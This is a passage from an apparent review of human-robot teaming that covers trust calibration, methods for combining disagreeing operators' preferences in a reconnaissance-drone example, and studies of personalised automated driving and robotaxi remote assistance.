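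Designers can also aim for less than maximum trust. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), a study of newly formed teams with 22 participants, including a police officer and a firefighter, seeks enough trust for the task. It treats trust as a combination of capability, predictability and integrity. An adaptive drone could become more predictable to its operator without becoming more capable, so it could meet a target for overall trust and still be weak in capability.

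Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest having the robot account for the possibility that its own model is wrong. The planner incurs a large penalty if the robot fails while nobody is watching, so it has an incentive not to encourage complete trust. For example, if the penalty is 3 for watching and 100 for an unnoticed failure, the operator should keep watching as long as the chance of a failure they could prevent is above 3%. However, the robot needs an accurate estimate of how often it fails. A drone whose threat detector is overconfident at night would encourage the operator to stop checking when checks are still needed.

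Guo and colleagues found that a planner placed a higher value on low trust when they had it treat the intelligence report as more accurate than the robot's own sensors, because a person with low trust would decide without the robot. A drone with a reliable estimate of its own accuracy could openly discourage reliance by telling the operator at dusk to check its threat reports. It could also ask for help when an estimate is doubtful. *When To Seek Help* estimates that a robot's requests for assistance on complex tasks can raise trust, and if the drone asked only in doubtful cases, its requests would also show the operator which other estimates need less checking.

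## Whose preferences should count when teammates disagree?

Suppose two operators share the reconnaissance drone. One sends it towards the open ground, and the other turns it back towards the valley. The right response depends on why they disagree, and there are four common reasons:

- One of them has made an error, such as misreading the map. The team should check the facts or follow whoever is more reliable.
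- They have different information. If only one knows about a gun position beside the fast route, that person should tell the other, and the software should correct the exposure cost.
- They have different roles. The pilot has to bring the drone home, while an analyst needs the pictures within ten minutes. The organisation should say which of them controls which decisions.
- They have different values. They agree on the facts and do the same job, but one has w = 0.2 and the other has w = 0.8. No further fact will settle this, so somebody has to choose a rule for trading one preference off against the other.

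The log of joystick movements may look the same in all four cases, but confusing them does harm. Two operators who both have w = 0.4 will disagree if only one of them knows about the gun. Software that treats this as a difference in values may look for a compromise, even though a short radio message about the gun would have led both operators to choose the valley.

A system could first check the causes of disagreement that are easiest to rule out. It could show both operators the same map, with the costs it assumes, and ask them again. If they now agree, one of them had made a mistake or lacked a fact. If not, it could ask which route each would choose in the other's job. A disagreement that neither step explains is probably about values. Operators rarely have time for this in flight, so it suits a debriefing better.

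### When one teammate is wrong

When teammates disagree because one of them is wrong, a simple rule is to follow whoever is more confident. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, using a task with right answers. Participants drove two identical-looking simulated robots for six seconds each, picked the one that responded faster to the controls, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each person did this 100 times. The researchers then used a computer to combine the answers of 80 people into 3,160 virtual pairs.

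When the two members of a pair disagreed, choosing the more confident answer gave the right answer more often than following the pair's better performer. But this method did worse than following the better performer when the members' success rates differed by more than 8 percentage points. It also did worse when both members' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, though it worked if at least one member was well calibrated.

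The members of each pair never met, so nobody deferred to a superior or persuaded a partner. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded people who gave nearly the same confidence rating every time, and a real team may include such people. Still, the rule is easy to apply and makes sense for questions such as whether a shape on the camera image is a power line. But when one operator prefers w = 0.2 and another prefers w = 0.8, the rule doesn't make sense, because confidence then shows only how strongly each operator feels.

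### Two operators and three routes

Adding a middle route along the edge of the woods, with a time cost and an exposure cost of 2.2 each, shows how different rules handle a clash of values.

| Route | Operator with w = 0.2 | Operator with w = 0.8 | Average | Worse-off operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Slow | −2.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Middle | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

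Averaging the rewards gives the fast and slow routes the same score and the middle route a lower one, just as if the drone had a single operator with w = 0.5. No value of w would select the middle route, because the better of the other two always scores at least −2.0.

A rule that maximises the worse-off operator's reward picks the middle route, since −2.2 is better than −2.6. This protects a minority, but the other operators can lose far more in total than the minority gains. If nine operators have w = 0.2 and one has w = 0.8, the rule still picks the middle route. Compared with the fast route, each of the nine loses 0.8 and the one gains 0.4.

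When two operators disagree, a vote between them is a tie. A third operator would break it, but a vote on first choices can never select the middle route, because it is nobody's first choice. Voting also ignores how much people care. Two operators with w = 0.45, who are almost indifferent, would outvote one with w = 0.8.

Under a chain of command, the drone uses the senior operator's weight. If that weight is 0.8, the drone flies down the valley and the junior operator gets −2.6. The rule is fast and predictable, and it makes clear who is responsible for the result.

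Over several missions, both operators do better by alternating between the fast and slow routes than by always taking the middle one, averaging −2.0 each instead of −2.2. But this helps only if they fly together often and can make up for a bad mission later, which they can't do if the enemy shoots down the drone on the first crossing.

Averaging has two further weaknesses. First, it assumes that a score of −1.4 means the same for both people. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 puts them on a common scale, but only by convention. If the cautious operator cares twice as much about the whole mission, doubling that person's scores gives the fast route an average of −3.3 and the slow route −2.7, so the drone takes the valley. The operators' choices can't show whether the doubling is justified, because someone who chooses very consistently may care more or may just be more careful. Second, averaging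 rewards exaggeration. If the cautious operator behaves as if w were 1, the average w rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the drone takes the valley.

### Crowd-PrefRL

When several people answer the same questions, software can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing the right answers. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used this idea to train simulated robots from raters' comparisons, based on how often the raters agreed with one another.

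Suppose operators A, B and C compare many pairs of routes, each pair has a right answer, and their mistakes are independent. A and B agree on 66% of the pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. Let r be the share of a person's answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. Then

agreement rate = (1 + r of one person × r of the other) / 2

The only positive values that fit all three rates are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, which correspond to error rates of 10%, 30% and 40%. The software can use these values as voting weights. If B and C choose the valley and A chooses the open ground, A wins by 0.8 to 0.6. In this example, the weighted vote would be right 90% of the time and a simple majority 83%.

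Crowd-PrefRL does the equivalent for a crowd at once. It computes the covariance matrix of the raters' answers and weights each rater by their entry in its leading eigenvector, a technique called the Spectral Meta-Learner. It then trains a reward model on the weighted votes with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Agreement rates alone can't show whether the group is right, because error rates of 90%, 70% and 60% would produce the same three figures. Chhan and colleagues therefore assume that most raters answer according to one true reward function. Their method also needs at least three people. If two operators agree 66% of the time, either could be the careless one, so the method can't help the pair who share the drone.

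All the raters were simulated, and most had error rates between 15% and 40%. The researchers created 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters, who compared the movements of a simulated walking robot. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points. The advantage grew as the raters' error rates varied more, because giving good raters extra weight then helped more.

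In one crowd of 15 raters, the weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate, and robots trained on it also performed better in all three tasks tested. In another crowd, the two votes were about equally accurate and the benefit was minimal. Every rater had to answer every question, which would be hard for a team whose members can spare only a few minutes each.

#### What happens to a minority

Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd split between two goals. Eleven raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. The raters' weights separated the two groups at about zero.

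A negative weight is worse than no weight because it reverses the operator's vote. Suppose 11 operators have w = 0.2 and four have w = 0.8. When the four choose the valley, the software would count their answers as evidence for the open ground. This is right if an operator has mixed up the two buttons, but if the operator has different values, the software counts every objection as support for the other side.

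The same weights can be used to detect a minority. In a simulated crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, the software sorted raters into two groups by weight and combined the answers within each group. The combined answers had an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. A designer could therefore check for a second group before combining any votes, and train a separate reward function for it.

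This works only while the questions force a choice between the two goals. After more training, the hopping robot's movements were either good or bad for both goals at once, so everyone gave similar answers and the data no longer showed separate groups. The weights also don't explain why a group disagrees. Four operators with an outdated map could produce the same pattern as four cautious ones, so the team would still have to ask them. Pref-GUIDE's voting version gives every rater equal weight, so it at least never reverses anyone's vote.

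### LEMUR

A system can keep a separate reward model for each person instead of combining their answers. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained each teacher's model only on that teacher's comparisons. It then trained six policies that weighted the teachers' rewards differently. One might count teacher A's reward at 80% and teacher B's at 20%. All six learned from a shared store of experience, which the software rescored whenever the reward models changed. Each person picks the policy that suits them best, rather than the software choosing a compromise.

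The main tests used two scripted teachers and four simulated tasks. In one task, one teacher weighted a running robot's speed at 60% and energy saving at 40%, and the other teacher did the reverse. LEMUR came closest to the performance of a version that had access to the teachers' true rewards. In the running task, it kept more than 90% of that version's performance even when the teachers' weights were 90/10 and 10/90. It also worked with three and four teachers.

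Two simpler methods hardly improved during training. One pooled everyone's answers into a single reward model, and the other averaged the separate models. The three drone routes show how pooling can fail. If both operators compare every pair of routes, each route wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the pooled model scores all three equally. Adikari and colleagues cite a proof that pooling behaves like a Borda count, a voting system that ranks options by how many others they beat.

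The failure of averaging is harder to explain. A LEMUR policy that counts both teachers about equally has nearly the same goal as the averaging method, so the goal can't be the whole problem. The shared experience may matter more, since removing it hurt LEMUR more than removing any other component tested.

The scoring also favoured LEMUR. Each teacher's score came from whichever of the six policies served that teacher best, so the two scores could come from different policies. That is fair when each operator has a drone, but not when two operators share one. A stricter test scored each method on its best single compromise policy, counting the worse-off teacher twice as heavily as the other. LEMUR scored 4,886 and PbMORL, another method that learns a set of policies, scored 3,313. Under this rule, the three drone routes all score −2.2. LEMUR's usual weighted sums would never select the middle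 route, for the same reason that averaging doesn't.

The default was 3,900 comparisons per teacher, although 260 gave adequate results. In the only test with people, the researchers acted as the two teachers and answered 200 comparisons each in under 30 minutes. The robot learned a gait between the two they wanted. The earlier feedback budget allows three comparisons per mission, so an operator would need 67 missions to answer 200.

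### A few representative rewards

Training a separate policy for every operator also means that each one has to be tested. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that medical exoskeletons need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and that doing all this for hundreds of personal versions would be impractical. Their method, PREC, trains a small number of reward functions for a varied population, and the organisation chooses how many.

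The software first learns a compact description of the robot's movements from everyone's recordings, without using any ratings. It then starts with a few reward models and repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the model that best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels.
2. It retrains each model on the labels of the people assigned to it. Everyone else's labels count for 5%, so that a model with only a few people doesn't overfit.

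Finally, it trains one policy for each reward model.

The tests used 30 simulated people and four simulated robots, with 50 or 100 labels per person. Kim and colleagues measured average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. With error-free labels, three or five policies beat every competing method on all three measures. This result mostly held when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

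The best number of policies depends on how much feedback each person gives. On one robot, PREC did much better overall than individual models when people gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, individual models had the highest average and geometric mean. A single shared policy served the least satisfied people surprisingly well when labels were scarce, but fell behind as people gave more conflicting labels.

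This favours using a few tested profiles rather than a personal one when operators can give only a few dozen answers. An organisation might approve drone policies for w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and assign each new operator to the nearest. Real operators may be harder to group than the simulated people, who chose labels by applying fixed weights to three features, because real operators' standards drift.

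Neither LEMUR nor PREC settles what one drone should do when two people want different routes. Adikari and colleagues explicitly leave open which trade-off is fair. Both methods preserve the disagreement so that someone can resolve it openly, whereas pooling preferences hides it in the reward function.

### Authority by role

Many teams reduce conflict by giving people different jobs. In a drone crew, a pilot may handle navigation while a payload operator controls the camera. If the payload operator repeatedly asks the pilot to slow down, the software should learn that the operator wants sharper pictures, not that the whole crew dislikes speed. It could use the pilot's feedback to set the weight on exposure to danger and the payload operator's to set the weight on image quality. The organisation would still have to decide how to balance these weights when a better picture requires a more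 dangerous route.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) distinguishes fixed limits on authority from authority that the team assigns during the task. For the drone, "only a pilot may land it" would be a fixed limit, and letting the analyst steer for the next two minutes a temporary assignment. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) adds that the interface should show who is in control, for how long, and who can override that person. When someone approves an action, it should also be clear whether they are approving one path, a period of time or a level of autonomy. Otherwise, an operator who approved one crossing of open ground may appear to have approved every crossing.

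### Handover and simultaneous commands

Two people can also send commands to the same robot at once. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) prevents this with leases. When an operator opens a robot's control panel, gives it a task or starts driving it, the software reserves that robot for them. Other operators see it in red and can't command it. If the holder stops using the robot, someone else can claim it. All operators have equal priority, so the first to claim a free robot gets it.

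Eighteen pairs of people used the system to search simulated buildings with three robots. Each pair worked once in the same room, where they saw the same virtual map and could talk, and once in separate rooms without talking. The leases prevented conflicting commands in both settings.

| | Same room | Separate rooms | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in 10 minutes | 3.9 | 4.2 | No |
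| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.4 | 3.3 | No |
| Clarity about who controlled a robot | 5.3 | 4.7 | No |
| Ease of handing over control | 5.0 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Understanding of the teammate's intentions | 5.7 | 4.3 | Yes |

For the last three rows, higher is better. People could tell who had control in either setting, but handing it over was easier when they shared a room. The study can't separate the effect of the shared map from that of talking. Adekoya and colleagues also didn't test the interface without leases, so the result shows that leases work as intended but doesn't show how much they help.

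A lease prevents conflicting commands but doesn't resolve the disagreement behind them. An operator with w = 0.2 who reaches the controls first can keep the drone on the fast route by continuing to control it. Leases work well in a search where both operators want the same thing, but badly when their values differ or one of them has just spotted a gun.

Leases could also help a system learn, because they record who was in control and so let the software keep each operator's preferences separate. At a handover, the software should switch to the new operator's profile. But if the drone is halfway across open ground, switching immediately from w = 0.2 to w = 0.8 could make it turn back just as the new operator is working out what it is doing. It would be safer for the drone to finish the crossing, unless the new operator objects, and apply the new profile from the next decision.

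### Putting a price on conflicts

Leases block conflicts, while a planner can also learn to avoid them. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, include their price in the reward that the whole team tries to maximise:

team reward = value of completed tasks − penalty for unfinished tasks − cost of operator switches − cost of incompatible choices − cost of control conflicts

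A late task is worth less than one completed on time. Each robot accepts at most one operator, who takes control after a handover and keeps it until the lease expires. The simulated operators learn which robot to help, and the robots learn which task to do and when to ask an operator for information.

In the largest simulation, with 16 robots, 6 operators and 112 tasks, the method achieved about 10 percentage points more of the mission's possible value than its best competitor. In the smallest, with 4 robots and 2 operators, another method did better. Yuan and colleagues tested the system with several parts removed, but never removed the conflict costs, so it is unclear whether those costs contributed to the improvement.

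Penalizing conflicts works well when the disagreement is about an error. If the drone is about to hit a power line, the loss is so large that the penalty for switching control hardly matters, while a trivial correction isn't worth a handover. But when the operators' values differ, with one at w = 0.2 and the other at w = 0.8, the fast and slow routes have the same average reward, so any penalty for switching leaves the decision with whoever already has control. The simulated operators shared one goal, so the tests could not produce this problem. With real operators, a designer should penalize accidental clashes but not deliberate objections, or the system will learn to avoid the people who object.

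### Doesn't the chain of command settle it?

An army or a fire service might say that it already settles disagreements by letting the commander decide. This is largely right for a clash of values during a mission, because the commander is accountable for the outcome and may know about the wider operation. Software that averaged the commander's preference with a subordinate's would undermine the commander's authority without anyone having agreed to it. The methods above mostly treat their teachers as equals, although members of real teams often have unequal authority.

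But a senior officer can still be wrong about the facts. If a junior operator knows about the gun, the commander needs to hear about it before deciding, and a system that discards junior operators' corrections would lose that warning. The earlier result on skill gaps supports following the better performer when the gap is large, but the senior officer may not be the better one at reading a camera image.

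A commander also can't settle every choice the drone makes. An order to photograph the bridge doesn't specify w, so the software will learn it from whoever handles the drone. If the commander takes over twice in a month and a junior operator takes over 40 times, a model trained on the pooled log will mostly reflect the junior operator's preferences, despite that person having less authority. A designer who wants the software to account for rank has to build that in.

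One way is for the commander to set limits and let the software adapt to each operator within them. If the commander chooses between two or three example missions and the answers imply a w of 0.6 to 0.9, the software would raise the first operator's 0.2 to 0.6 and leave the second operator's 0.8 alone. The drone would then fly down the valley for both. With limits of 0.3 to 0.7, it would still take the fast route for one and the slow route for the other, and the commander would have accepted that difference in advance. (Safety rules limit the commander too, which a later section covers.)

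Operators of equal rank, or from two organisations with separate commanders, may have nobody to set those limits. They would need to agree before take-off on who decides or whether to take turns. Otherwise, once the drone reaches the open ground, whoever claims the first-come lease will decide.

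## What has been tested in driving?

Designers who train a system to copy operators' demonstrations assume that operators want it to act as they would themselves. Driving is a good setting for testing this assumption because most adults already have a driving style, which researchers can compare with the style those adults choose for an automated car.

### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

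*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), an early test, suggested that people don't want an automated car to drive the way they do. Fifteen students drove through 14 traffic situations in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four automated cars: one defensive, one aggressive, one that reproduced the student's own earlier driving and one that reproduced another student's. The students did not know that one of the cars was copying them, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to hide it.

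On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. But this preference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and when a car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, the students on average chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

They were also poor at recognising their own driving style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had identified the wrong one. One student said a car left more room than they would have, when it was repeating exactly what they had done. A recording of someone's driving is therefore an unreliable guide to how that person wants to be driven. Asking people whether the car should "drive like you" doesn't solve the problem, because they are often wrong about how they drive.

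Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, got a different result on a motorway near Stuttgart. Their 42 participants, all Mercedes-Benz employees, first drove normally and then drove the way they would want an automated car to drive. The two styles did not differ significantly. They later rode the same route in a defensive automated car, with a safety driver who intervened about a quarter of the time. People whose own style resembled the car's rated its comfort 2.26 on average, out of a best possible 3, while people who normally drove more aggressively rated it 1.83.

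This is weaker evidence for imitation than it seems. The car always drove defensively, so the people who matched it were fairly cautious drivers, and nobody tried a car more aggressive than themselves. Brisk drivers were less comfortable in a very cautious car, but the ratings don't show whether they would have enjoyed one as brisk as they are. People who demonstrate their ideal style are also driving, so they have control that a passenger lacks. Participants described their own driving as sportier when they imagined it from the passenger seat, which may explain why many people want an automated car to drive more calmly than they do.

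Other studies conflict too. Vasile and colleagues review some earlier studies in which both aggressive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive car, and another in which people preferred their own style. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes research in which people who trusted self-driving cars wanted one that matched their own driving. The review *Designing The Drive* (2025) summarises a simulator study of 36 drivers in which a personalised car scored 5 for comfort and a standard one 4.6, and reports this as no difference.

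The newest evidence supports the original finding. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive on a simulated motorway, then adjust an automated car on a touchscreen until they were comfortable with it. The participants chose lower speeds, smoother acceleration, more central lane positions and longer following distances than in their own driving. Everyone drove manually first, and the software may account for some of the difference. Lane position is weak evidence of a preference because an automated car can hold the centre of a lane more steadily than most people, whatever settings they choose. The lower speeds and longer following distances are stronger evidence.

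A sensible default would therefore be somewhat calmer than the driver's own style, but less so for people who already drive cautiously, and easy for anyone to adjust. The adjustment may stay valid for a while, since *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* tested 28 people a year apart and found that what made them uncomfortable was fairly stable.

### A cruise control that learns from the pedals

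*Identifying Preferred Driving Styles of Automated Vehicles Through Drivers’ Feedback* (2025) notes that little is known about how drivers communicate the driving style they want. They may do so by correcting the car. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the Porsche study from February 2026, tested this with a cruise control that uses a map to choose the car's speed. The production version slows for bends and never exceeds the speed limit, but it keeps no record of corrections, so a driver who dislikes its speed in one bend has to correct it there on every trip.

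The researchers wrote an algorithm that turns each press of a pedal into a new speed plan for that stretch of road:

1. It stretches the correction backwards, because people react late. The end stays where it was, and the start moves earlier by half the correction's length, up to a maximum of three seconds of driving. Near sharp bends it moves less.
2. It adjusts the speeds near the start so that the car won't jump from one speed to another.
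3. It averages the result with the system's own plan, because people tend to overreact when they are dissatisfied.
4. It smooths the averaged speeds.

Suppose the system plans 80 km/h, and the driver presses the accelerator between the 100-metre and 140-metre marks and reaches 90. The stretched correction starts at the 80-metre mark, and the target speed for the next drive peaks at about 85 km/h. If the driver reaches 90 again, the peak target becomes about 87.5. Drivers can also change the set speed with a lever, and the software copies those changes without averaging.

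Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried it in a simulator on a moving platform. The route was a winding 4.5 km rural road that took about three and a half minutes to drive. The drivers used the ordinary system first, twice with corrections and once without. The adaptive version then started from their corrections on the second drive. They repeated the same sequence with this version, and the software updated its plan after each drive with corrections.

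| Measure | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1–5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Driving time under any intervention | 55% | 23% |
| Driving time with a pedal correction | 22% | 12% |
| Driving time with a changed set speed | 40% | 12% |

All of these differences were significant. Most of the fall in interventions came from the lever. Each lever movement counted as an intervention for as long as the changed speed stayed active, so the 55% includes time when drivers weren't actively correcting the car. With the adaptive version, only new changes counted, because the car stored the old ones. Drivers benefited from not having to repeat their changes, but the fall in pedal corrections from 22% to 12% is a better indication of how much less they objected to the car's driving.

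The fixed order is the study's main weakness. People had already driven the same road five times, including two practice runs, before they tried the adaptive version, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity. The researchers had also told them that the systems adjust to drivers' preferences in some way. Anyone who expected this of the ordinary system would have been disappointed when it didn't adjust, and may have rated it lower as a result. A random order would have needed a longer session, because the adaptive version learned from corrections to the ordinary one.

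Using one repeated route also limits what the results show. The software attaches each lesson to a place, so it would have no information about the driver's preferences on an unfamiliar road and would suit a commute much better than a holiday trip. The group chose this design because its earlier work found that drivers regularly correct the car in particular bends but not in others that look similar.

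The software also learned from pedal presses that drivers hadn't intended. Those drivers found the mistakes difficult and irritating to undo, and the averaging helps explain why. If an accidental press raises the planned speed from 80 to 85 km/h, braking back to 80 on the next drive lowers it only to about 82.5. The researchers suggest classifying the reason for each correction and learning only from corrections a driver repeats over several trips. That would filter out most accidental presses, but the car would take longer to learn changes the driver wanted.

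Drivers' most common complaint was that the car gave no reason for its speed. It might display a set speed of 70 km/h but drive faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier lap. Of the 43 drivers, 40 rated the adaptive version's speeds higher, but only 34 gave it higher general satisfaction, and several said the lack of communication was the main reason they preferred the ordinary system overall. They suggested an icon or a short message, which would take little attention.

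Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a machine can learn an operator's preferences from takeovers. These drivers were correcting a car that already drove safely, whereas the students who trained a simulated car with Predictive Preference Learning were mostly preventing crashes. The researchers also asked the drivers whether they liked the result. Studies of personalised driving usually skip this question and measure how closely the car copies its driver.

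### Habits and instructions in Drive My Way

The Porsche system stores what a driver wanted at a particular bend, but it can't detect that the driver is late for work today. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines long-term preferences with instructions for the current trip. Thirty people answered a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. One neural network converts each questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for short stretches of driving. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same person and less similar when they don't. The driving software can then use a new person's questionnaire to predict how that person drives.

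For the current trip, the user says something like "I'm in a rush". During training, a language model turned such remarks into settings for a reward function, and experts reviewed them:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

An aggressive instruction gives efficiency more weight, raises the preferred speed and lets the car come closer to a collision before it loses the safety reward. The software leaves basic route planning to an existing model, SimLingo, and learns small changes to its speed and steering.

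#### Simulator scores

The researchers tested how the car drove with each type of instruction, and ended a run as soon as it had a collision.

| Measure | Conservative | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive My Way, successful routes | 71.6% | 71.0% | 67.4% |
| Drive My Way, average speed (m/s) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| SimLingo, successful routes | 65.6% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| SimLingo, average speed (m/s) | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

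Drive My Way was 25% faster with an aggressive instruction than with a conservative one, while SimLingo was only 6% faster given the same instructions. A version of Drive My Way with fixed reward weights succeeded on about 71% of routes whatever the instruction, but adapting the weights to an aggressive instruction lowered that rate by about 4 percentage points. Even with the conservative instruction, Drive My Way failed on more than a quarter of the routes, which were deliberately difficult.

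#### Human ratings

Ten evaluators compared recordings of people's driving with the software's imitation and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. For the four drivers the paper examines most closely, the average ratings were between 7.8 and 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for a competing method. Two of the four had contributed no driving data to the personalisation, which suggests that the questionnaire carries useful information about how people drive.

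The evaluators, however, judged whether the car drove like a certain person, not whether that person would enjoy riding in it. If Basu and colleagues are right, a perfect imitation would often be more aggressive than the person wants. The trip instructions could partly correct this, since someone who finds the car too fast could ask it to slow down, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether people would use them that way.

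Five evaluators also watched clips and scored how well the car followed its instructions, how smoothly it drove and how safe it seemed. Drive My Way received between 7.2 and 9.3 out of 10, and SimLingo between 6.0 and 7.6. In all four types of traffic situation, two evaluators gave Drive My Way their highest mark for conservative driving, two for aggressive driving and one for neutral driving. The evaluators therefore seem to have partly rated how much they liked the driving, not just how well the car followed its instructions.

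### What is on the road now?

Production cars mostly let drivers choose a style from a menu. Tesla introduced selectable driving modes in 2021, according to Singh, in *Tesla to Add New ‘Hurry’ Mode to FSD Driving Profiles*, and its supervised self-driving software now has five. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, part of the owner's manual, describes them:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
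| Sloth (the default) | Stays at or below the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster still, with frequent lane changes |

Drivers can switch speed profiles with a scroll wheel while the car is moving. The wheel used to set an exact allowance above the speed limit. According to the October 2025 release notes reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025), the software now works out a speed from the selected profile, the limit and the surrounding traffic. The car keeps the last choice for the next trip and stores it with the driver's other settings.

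A menu avoids many of the problems in the Porsche study. A slip of the foot doesn't count as a preference, and drivers know why the car's behaviour has changed because they changed it themselves. But each profile combines several preferences. None of the five is described as fast with few lane changes, so a driver who wants that has to compromise. *STAGE* (2026), a newer research model, treats aggressiveness as a continuous scale. This would allow finer adjustments, but a driver with only that scale still couldn't adjust speed and lane changes separately.

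Robotaxis have no driver but still depend on people. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide after the fleet more than doubled in 2025. A car that can't determine how to proceed can send a request for help to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles.

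This ratio is far higher than most of the fan-out figures for robots because the agents answer requests instead of watching the cars. The car can use or reject their advice. Waymo also reported over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which would average only about 1.8 minutes per ride even if they were never idle. The true figure must be lower, but Waymo hasn't published it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo, Tesla and five other companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) also gives no ratio of staff to vehicles for Aurora's driverless trucks.

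Remote workers at most of these companies can only advise the car, but Tesla's can also drive it at up to 10 mph. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

#### Does any of this feedback train the car?

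No deployed driving software is publicly known to be trained on its operators' choices or corrections. Porsche's production cruise control doesn't record corrections. Neither Tesla's manual, which explains how the car stores a driver's chosen profile, nor Waymo's account of remote assistance mentions training. Aurora comes closest, because it records remote assistance sessions and reviews them for "product enhancements", which might include training the driving software or might only mean improving the screens its staff use. Companies could be training on such data without announcing it.

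If they do, the cars would mostly learn facts from remote assistance, such as how to get past an unusual road closure. Training one shared model on every customer's choice of profile would move the default towards the average customer but would not help the car suit individual customers.

### People who don't hold the controls

A robotaxi passenger has preferences but usually can't take over. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) found that software for reading facial expressions failed to detect participants' discomfort. Participants also rated their comfort continuously during the ride, and these ratings varied clearly with how the car drove. A pedestrian in the car's path made no difference to their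 comfort when the car drove calmly, but caused the worst discomfort of the experiment when it drove dynamically. Modelling comfort from the car's movements and participants' skin conductance was more successful, though few passengers would want to wear a sensor in a taxi.

Passengers in private cars have a related problem. A driver who commutes alone can teach the car to take bends quickly, and it will then do the same with the family on board at the weekend. The car may feel faster to them than to the driver, who can brake. Storing preferences by driver, as Tesla does, doesn't help, because the same driver may want a calmer car when carrying passengers. The Porsche system could prompt the driver to enter who is on board, or the driver could switch to a gentler profile, but both depend on the driver noticing or caring that passengers are uncomfortable.

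People outside the car have even less influence. When Drive My Way receives an aggressive instruction, it saves its occupant a few seconds by turning left through a tighter gap in traffic, and an oncoming driver may have to brake. Its reward function accounts for collision risk and smoothness but has no term for delaying or frightening others. The rules for combining teammates' preferences leave these people out too, because they count only people who have given feedback. The studies of driving preferences described here collected feedback only from people in the car or evaluators watching recordings. Researchers could also collect it in advance from people outside the car, for example by asking pedestrians and cyclists to compare recordings of a car passing them at different speeds and distances.

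## What has been tested in defence and search and rescue?

An operator may be unable to correct a drone that has flown behind a ridge, or an underwater vehicle that has dived, until it comes back, whereas a driver who dislikes how a car takes a bend can press a pedal. The vehicle has to plan over a map using whatever the operator told it beforehand. The operator usually knows which areas matter but can't write that knowledge down as a reward function.

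*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) gives an example based on the first author's volunteer rescue work in Colorado. A 23-year-old backpacker is overdue in the mountains. He has just been through a breakup, so rescuers will look more closely at cliffs in case he is suicidal. Snow and high winds the day before make it more likely that he is on ground sheltered from the west. There are recent campsites in two valleys, but another team is already covering the northern one. Each fact changes the value of searching some part of the map, and the next incident will involve different facts, so records of old missions are a poor guide.

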